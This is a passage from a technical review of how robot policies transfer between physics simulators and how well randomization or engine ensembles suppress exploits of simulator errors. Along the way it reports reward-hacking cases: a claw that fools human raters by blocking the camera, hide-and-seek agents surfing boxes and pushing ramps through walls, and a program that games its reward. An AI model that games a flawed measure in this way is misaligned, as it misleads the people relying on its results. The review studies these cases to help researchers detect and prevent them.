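A result can also shrink in a second engine because it was never reliable in the first. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make a simulated humanoid walk more smoothly. Their method adjusts the penalties for rough motion during training and uses scores from an AI model that judges how good the gait looks. In one long MuJoCo run, it cut joint acceleration, a measure of jerky movement, by 59.5 percent compared with an earlier method. In IsaacLab, a different simulator, the advantage was only 2.2 percent, which is within noise.

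When Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison in MuJoCo with three seeds, the improvement fell to 7.2 percent, with a p-value of 0.45. That drop accounts for 52 of the 57 points lost between the first MuJoCo result and IsaacLab, so most of the loss occurred without a change of engine. Without the repeat, the gait would seem to depend on something peculiar to MuJoCo.

Luck may not explain the whole drop, because the repeated runs started from scratch, while the original run continued from policies already trained for 10 million steps. Three seeds are also too few to rule out a modest real improvement. Still, the 59.5 percent figure can't serve as the baseline for measuring what was lost in IsaacLab.

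The effect of a different time step could be mistaken for a difference between engines if the researcher leaves each simulator at its default step. When Fu and colleagues retrained in MuJoCo with a coarser step of 1/60 of a second, joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold. They explain that finer steps average out brief spikes in contact force.

The random seed can also determine whether a policy transfers at all. For the cart-pole task, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained 100 policies in Gym with another algorithm, DQN. In ODE, about ten scored around 200, but the average across all 100 was 67. A test of only one policy could therefore have suggested perfect transfer or complete failure.

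### Testing in both directions

If policies from engine A fail in B, training new ones in B and running them in A helps to narrow down the cause. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro did this for a single and a double pendulum, each balanced on a moving cart:

| Task and algorithm | Bullet to MuJoCo | MuJoCo to Bullet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single pendulum, SAC | 152.8 → 2.4 | 199.5 → 130.2 |
| Single pendulum, DDPG | 174.5 → 6.0 | 17.3 → 104.9 |
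| Double pendulum, PPO | 1,855 → 95 | 1,709 → 1,141 |

In each cell, the first number is the average score in the training engine and the second is the score in the other engine. Policies trained in Bullet failed almost completely in MuJoCo, while those trained in MuJoCo kept much of their score in Bullet. A researcher who tested only transfer from Bullet to MuJoCo would conclude that policies don't transfer between these engines.

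DDPG policies that had barely learned the task in MuJoCo scored six times as high in Bullet, so Bullet's version was probably easier. Policies trained on an easier version may fail on a harder one without exploiting anything. This is a simpler explanation for the one-way failure than an error in Bullet that its policies exploit.

In *UniLab*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how policies transfer in both directions between two physics engines. The UniLab training system runs physics on ordinary processors and learning on a graphics processor, and it supports two engines: MuJoCoUni, which runs many copies of MuJoCo together, and MotrixSim. They trained one policy per engine for each of four tasks with the Unitree G1 humanoid, then ran every policy for 100 episodes in both engines.

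| Task | Trained in | Return, training → other engine | Episodes completed | Joint position error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking | MotrixSim | 408.4 → 405.5 | 100 → 100 | not applicable |
| Walking | MuJoCoUni | 354.4 → 354.0 | 100 → 100 | not applicable |
| Dance | MotrixSim | 45.3 → 45.2 | 100 → 100 | 2.2 → 2.2 cm |
| Dance | MuJoCoUni | 45.4 → 45.3 | 100 → 100 | 2.0 → 2.0 cm |
| Shuttle run | MotrixSim | 45.8 → 42.3 | 100 → 92 | 5.2 → 5.7 cm |
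| Shuttle run | MuJoCoUni | 32.6 → 32.0 | 97 → 91 | 5.2 → 5.3 cm |
| Wall flip | MotrixSim | 84.5 → 79.5 | 100 → 100 | 4.5 → 6.0 cm |
| Wall flip | MuJoCoUni | 80.6 → 77.4 | 100 → 100 | 4.3 → 6.2 cm |

The reward settings differed between engines, so returns are comparable only within a row. Walking and dancing hardly changed. The shuttle run lost some episodes in both directions, although the drop from 97 to 91 could be chance. Jia and colleagues conclude that the policies generalize across the two engines, and the results mostly support that for these policies.

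The test used one policy per engine and task, so it can't show how much the results would vary between training runs. It also leaves out the robot-hand tasks that UniLab supports. These would be a harder test because a grasp depends on many simultaneous contacts, which engines handle differently.

In the wall flip, the return fell by only 4 to 6 percent and the robot completed every episode, but its joints were 33 to 44 percent farther from the reference motion. A large change in movement can therefore barely affect the return, so the return isn't enough on its own. The error grew in both directions of transfer, so each policy was probably tuned to its own engine, and there is no sign that only one engine had something to exploit.

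### Steps of a sound test

1. Match the robot and its motors. Compare masses, joint limits, torque limits, rotor inertia, delays and time steps, then send the same commands to the robot in both engines and check that the joints move alike. Valassakis and colleagues used a similar check against a real arm, adjusting motor gains, damping and joint friction until the simulated response matched. Identical numbers aren't enough, as the rotor inertia case showed.

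The policy's inputs must also match. In Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's experiments, most of the inputs for a four-legged "ant" were unused placeholders in Bullet but contained real measurements in MuJoCo, so the policies trained in Bullet were bound to perform poorly in MuJoCo. Randomization may also differ unintentionally between engines. UniLab skips any variation that an engine doesn't support and logs the omission, so the researcher needs to read the log. Before running the policy, it helps to have the robot stand still in both engines. If its feet slide, the contact settings need attention first.

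2. Train with several seeds and test every resulting policy. If a fraction f of training runs produce policies that transfer, the chance that n runs all fail is (1 − f)ⁿ. When half of them transfer, five seeds will all fail only 3 percent of the time. When a tenth transfer, as with the DQN policies moved from Gym to ODE, five seeds will all fail 59 percent of the time, and it takes 22 to bring that below 10 percent. The researcher should also repeat the result in the original engine, to learn how much scores vary without any change of physics.

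3. Test in both directions, and compare each policy's score after the move with that of policies trained in the test engine. If those also score poorly, the task may simply be harder there. If policies fail in both directions, the simulations probably still differ in some basic way. If only the policies from one engine fail, that engine may contain an exploitable error or an easier version of the task.

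4. Inspect the behavior as well as the score. Watch the episodes in both engines, and compare foot slip, joint positions and the timing of contacts. PolySim's success rate, for example, could not reflect a change in gait that stayed within its error limit. When a policy fails, the first movement that differs between the engines suggests which artifact to measure and correct. A policy that passes needs the same contact measurements, because both engines may reward the same exploit.

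## How many exploits were suppressed, and which kinds survived?

Nobody knows what fraction of simulator exploits these methods remove. To measure it, researchers would have to train policies without a filter (domain randomization, a simulator ensemble or a cross-simulator test), label the behaviors that depend on an error in the simulator's physics, then apply the filter and count how many remain. No published study seems to have done this. Failure rates give a rougher estimate. In three experiments, adding a filter removed between 10 and 100 percent of failures, depending on the baseline and the standard of success. Those figures include failures caused by ordinary modelling errors, so they don't show how many exploits disappeared.

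Collections of anecdotes, such as the one by Lehman and colleagues, can't supply the missing count because they don't record how many training runs produced nothing unusual. A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), presents 26 more anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them new first-hand accounts.

### A count of labelled artifacts

The audit of robot benchmarks by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to a direct count of exploits. Their software flags an episode when an object has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 meters per second, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 meters per second in a single physics step. It then discards cases that gravity or a push from the robot can explain.

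After labelling the episodes, the team corrected the faulty threshold in PhysX and reran the benchmark's scripted demonstrations. Episodes with an artifact fell from 18 to 1 on the can-and-basket task and from 6 to 0 on a bowl-stacking task, a combined drop of 96 percent. But the team fixed the error instead of varying the physics, and scripted demonstrations can't learn to exploit anything.

The same audit shows that failure counts are an imperfect substitute for labels, because a policy can also fail for reasons unrelated to the artifact. With the corrected threshold, none of LingBot-VA's 100 new episodes contained an artifact, but two still failed, down from 11 under the original threshold.

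### Estimates from failure rates

Without labels, the nearest available figure is the share of failures removed:

share removed = 1 − (failure rate with the filter / failure rate without it).

| Comparison | What counts as failure | Failures without the filter | Failures with it | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing's gaits: one engine or four | Robot doesn't walk | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 100% |
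| Dactyl: no randomization or all of it | Fewer than 5 targets | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 67% |
| Dactyl, same trials | Fewer than 10 targets | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 60% |
| Dactyl, same trials | Fewer than 20 targets | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 40% |
| PolySim: Isaac Sim or three engines | Motion fails in MuJoCo | 96.4% | 43.6% | 55% |
| PolySim: Genesis or three engines | Motion fails in MuJoCo | 87.9% | 43.6% | 50% |
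| PolySim: Isaac Gym or three engines | Motion fails in MuJoCo | 50.0% | 43.6% | 13% |

The first row counts the single-engine gait that managed half a step as a failure. Boeing tested only eight ensemble gaits. All eight succeeded, but the 95 percent interval for their true failure rate extends up to about 37 percent. At that rate, eight gaits in a row would still succeed about once in 40 attempts. If single-engine gaits really fail seven times in eight, the share of failures removed could be as low as 58 percent.

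The result also depends on what counts as walking. Six of the eight ensemble gaits performed about as well as a hand-designed gait. If that were the standard, two ensemble gaits would fail, compared with seven or eight single-engine gaits, a reduction of 71 to 75 percent.

Dactyl's figures are even more sensitive to the success threshold. Randomization removed every failure if success means reaching one target, but 10 percent of failures if it means reaching 50. These figures come from the same 20 trials by Andrychowicz and colleagues.

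The calculation also can't show how much each of Dactyl's randomizations contributed. With a threshold of five targets, the fully randomized policy had 57 percent fewer failures than the one trained without physics randomization, and 63 percent fewer than the one trained without added effects such as backlash and delay. These reductions add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't be separate contributions. For observation noise, the formula gives a reduction of minus 200 percent, because the policy trained without it failed once and the fully randomized policy failed three times. With ten trials each, this difference could easily be due to chance.

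Each Dactyl condition also involved only one trained policy, so its ten trials can't show how much a second training run would differ. That variation can matter. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) compared uniform random sampling of simulator settings with a method that learns which settings to sample. It tested five policies per method on a real robot, with 25 goals per policy in each test setting. The uniformly randomized policies performed unpredictably, while the policies trained with learned sampling were more consistent.

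For PolySim, the share of exploits removed depends mostly on which single engine is the baseline. The figures from Lei and colleagues also measure failures in a fourth simulator, MuJoCo, and a motion that fails there might still work on the real robot.

There is no comparable estimate for cross-simulator tests. These tests reject finished policies instead of changing them, and researchers rarely run the rejected policies on a robot to learn which rejections were correct.

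### Why these figures can't serve as exploit counts

Suppose that a fraction x of the failures without a filter come from exploits. The filter removes a share a of these and a share b of all other failures. The overall share removed is then

S = ax + b(1 − x).

An experiment that reports only S leaves a undetermined. Suppose S is 60 percent, as in one of the Dactyl comparisons:

| Failures caused by exploits (x) | Possible share of exploits removed (a) |
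| --- | --- |
| 20% | 0 to 100% |
| 50% | 20 to 100% |
| 80% | 50 to 75% |

If exploits cause a fifth of the failures, the filter could have removed all of them or none. The ranges assume that the filter causes no new failures. If it does cause some, for example by making a policy too cautious, we can infer even less from S.

None of the three experiments measured x, and it probably varies widely between tasks. In the audit by Zhou and colleagues, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on the five container tasks (91 percent) contained a contact artifact, compared with 12 of 146 (8 percent) on the other 45 tasks in the same engine. These artifacts weren't learned exploits, but the difference shows that it would be risky to assume one value of x for every robot.

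When removal is complete, no algebra is needed, because S can be 100 percent only if a is also 100 percent. This applies to the eight ensemble gaits that Boeing tested, but any number of the seven failures without the ensemble, from none to all, may have been exploits.

In the walking experiments on Cassie, the formula gives 100 percent for policies with memory, even though there was no known exploit to suppress. Besides varying the suspect center of mass, Siekmann and colleagues widened the range of any parameter that seemed to be wrong and to affect the robot's behavior, so the randomization may have worked mainly by covering these known weaknesses of the model.

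The method also misses exploits that don't cause failure. If a gait gains a little speed from a contact error in the simulator but still works on the real robot, it counts as a success with or without the filter, even if the filter removes the extra speed.

Averaging the three results of 100, 60 and 50 percent gives 70 percent, but that number wouldn't describe any particular robot or filter because the experiments count different things. Boeing counted separately evolved gaits, Andrychowicz and colleagues counted repeated trials of one policy, and Lei and colleagues averaged success over simulated motions. The filters also differed. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested parameter randomization with Dactyl, while the other two experiments tested ensembles.

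### Errors that every sample or engine shares

The argument that some exploits will survive is stronger than the evidence on how many do. An exploit can survive if every simulation used for training contains the error behind it. A stress test by Zhou and colleagues shows how easily this can happen when only the parameters vary. They placed a simulated can in a basket in 300 slightly different positions, with no robot present, and counted how often the engine threw it at least 4 centimeters at a speed of 1 meter per second or more.

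| Simulation | Positions from which the can was thrown |
| --- | --- |
| PhysX, benchmark settings | 91% |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% |
| MuJoCo, default contacts | 5% |
| MuJoCo, faster removal of overlap | 42% |

Changing the can's mass made almost no difference, although mass is one of the properties that engineers randomize most often. Adding solver iterations didn't help either, and the can's median speed rose from 8.8 to 16.8 meters per second. Switching to MuJoCo removed most of the ejections under its default contact settings, which remove an overlap over a time constant of 20 milliseconds. When the team shortened this to 8 milliseconds, ejections became common again.

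These numbers allow a rough estimate of an ensemble's effect. Suppose a policy that could benefit from such an ejection trained half the time in PhysX and half in MuJoCo, each with its original settings. The exploit would work in about 48 percent of trials. With the scores from the earlier example, a severe exploit (10 when it works, 0 when it fails) would average 4.8, less than a legitimate behavior that always scores 6. A mild exploit (10 when it works, 5 when it fails) would average 7.4 and survive.

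No published case seems to confirm that a learned exploit survived because all the engines in an ensemble shared the error it relied on. Boeing's underwater controllers come closest, but Boeing didn't establish that the controllers had benefited from an error in the engines' shared water model.

### Errors in a common robot description

Different engines in an ensemble can also share the same mistake in the robot model. In PolySim, Lei and colleagues use a single specification for the robot's shape, masses, motors and friction to make the simulations comparable, but this also copies any mistake in the specification to every simulator. If the specification left out collisions between the robot's legs, for example, a gait in which one leg passed through the other would work in every engine.

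A simulated game of hide-and-seek produced one exploit from the description of the agents and another from the engine. Dharna and colleagues recount that the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the designers had modelled an agent's movement as a force on its own body, which worked whether or not the agent was touching the ground. Another engine given the same description would probably allow box surfing too.

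The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at a particular angle so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This exploit depended on how MuJoCo handles contact, so it might have failed in another engine. The researchers weren't comparing filters, and the account describes no test in a second engine. It does show that agents can find other exploits after one is removed. In an earlier version, the hiders won by carrying a wall away across an endless floor. After the researchers enclosed the floor, the agents found the box and ramp exploits.

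On physical robots, the known problems of this kind are ordinary modelling errors, not confirmed exploits. For example, the lack of joint friction in Saturn Lite's model survived both parameter randomization and a test in a second simulator. The usual randomization ranges also leave out joint flexibility, which can't be reproduced by varying the masses and other properties of rigid bodies. In a simulated test in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, adding joint flexibility cut a humanoid's walking speed to 0.06 meters per second, 92 percent below the commanded speed, although the robot kept stepping.

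According to Aljalbout and colleagues, robot descriptions usually come from design files and rarely include manufacturing tolerances, wear or slack in the gears. Simulators also rarely model the battery, whose voltage falls under load and with age. The lower voltage reduces the torque the motors can produce when a fast movement needs it most.

### Artifacts that a policy can recognize

A policy with memory could in theory keep an exploit by using it only in simulations where it works. There seems to be no documented example of this, but experiments have demonstrated part of the mechanism. Dactyl's memory contained information about the block's size, and Siekmann and colleagues found that the memory of their walking policies encoded physical parameters of the simulation. The policies could have used this information for legitimate adaptation, and neither team checked whether a policy could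 also recognize a contact error in the simulator.

On a real robot hand, Dactyl sometimes dropped the block soon after a trial began. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the policy may have misidentified some aspect of its surroundings. A similar mistake could trigger an exploit on hardware.

Training with varied physics has also created an exploit of its own. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that changed the resistance of a simulated robot's joints while two policies learned to move. The program earned reward when the first policy outperformed the second, which should have led it to find conditions that were difficult but possible. Instead, it seemed to distinguish between the policies, and it gained reward by applying noticeably stronger forces to the second. The researchers never fully worked out how it distinguished them, but the policies may have moved differently enough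 to reveal which was which.

### Faults in the reward or sensing

Changing the physics does not remove an exploit that depends on how the designers measure success. In another case from the same collection, people judged video clips of a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp an object. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Different friction coefficients or a second physics engine would have produced the same misleading picture. The researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues.

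This kind of exploit can arise even without a simulator. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real electronic circuit to produce a steady signal at 25 kilohertz. Their score rewarded any measurable output, a frequency close to the target, and a steady rhythm. The highest-scoring circuit was effectively a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. Its output looked steady during the 2-millisecond measurement, but an oscilloscope showed that the frequency fluctuated rapidly. More accurate simulated physics could not have prevented this, because the circuit and the radio waves were real, but measuring for longer or testing each circuit in several rooms might have.

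Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies for robots that work around humans could also exploit wrong assumptions about how people behave. For example, if every simulated person stepped aside for the robot, the policy could learn to drive straight at people, whichever physics engine was used. Aljalbout and colleagues don't give a documented case.

### Unwanted behavior that real physics permits

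Some behaviors survive because they aren't simulator exploits. The clearest documented example is the dragged foot in one of the ensemble gaits that Boeing evolved. An earlier robot, trained in a single, more precise simulator, had also dragged its left foot in both simulation and reality. Better physics or more engines probably wouldn't remove a gait that works on a real floor. To prevent it, the designer has to penalize dragging or require the foot to leave the ground.

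Simple limits can rule out other unwanted gaits. For the earlier robot, Boeing ended a simulated run if the torso touched the ground or rose well above its starting height, which discouraged jumping. Neither limit prevented the robot from dragging its foot.

Batra and colleagues removed the rule that normally ends a simulated humanoid's run when its torso drops too low, and rewarded the search algorithm for finding new ways to move. Dharna and colleagues report that the humanoid immediately fell over and propelled itself along on its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. It isn't known whether this would work on a real floor, so it could be either an exploit of simulated friction or a physically possible gait that nobody wanted.

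Few reports from 2025 and 2026 describe unwanted behavior that persisted on physical robots. In *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoids to move in the style of recorded human motion, the team had already randomized the simulation, but the ankles of a real Unitree G1 were still too stiff when they first ran the final policy on it. They responded by varying the roughness of the ground in simulation, but only after the halfway point of training, so that the policy could first learn the style of the motion on a flat surface.

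A stiff ankle may have worked well in training because the sole always landed flush on a flat floor, but on uneven ground the ankle has to flex. If so, the behavior came from a condition the training simulations shared, and it was probably an ordinary modelling error, since a stiff ankle doesn't require impossible physics. But a mismatch in the ankle motors could produce the same symptom. Another humanoid in the project, Atlas R1, had high static friction in its ankle linkage, and the team randomized joint friction for that robot instead.

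Two problems described earlier, both from 2025, also persisted on hardware. Saturn Lite fell when walking forward, and the B1 robot shook when it raised its arm. Neither team identified a simulator exploit. The small number of reports is weak evidence that such behavior is rare, because engineers usually correct a problem before recording final results. *HuMBLE*, for example, mentions the stiff ankles only to explain why the team added rough ground.
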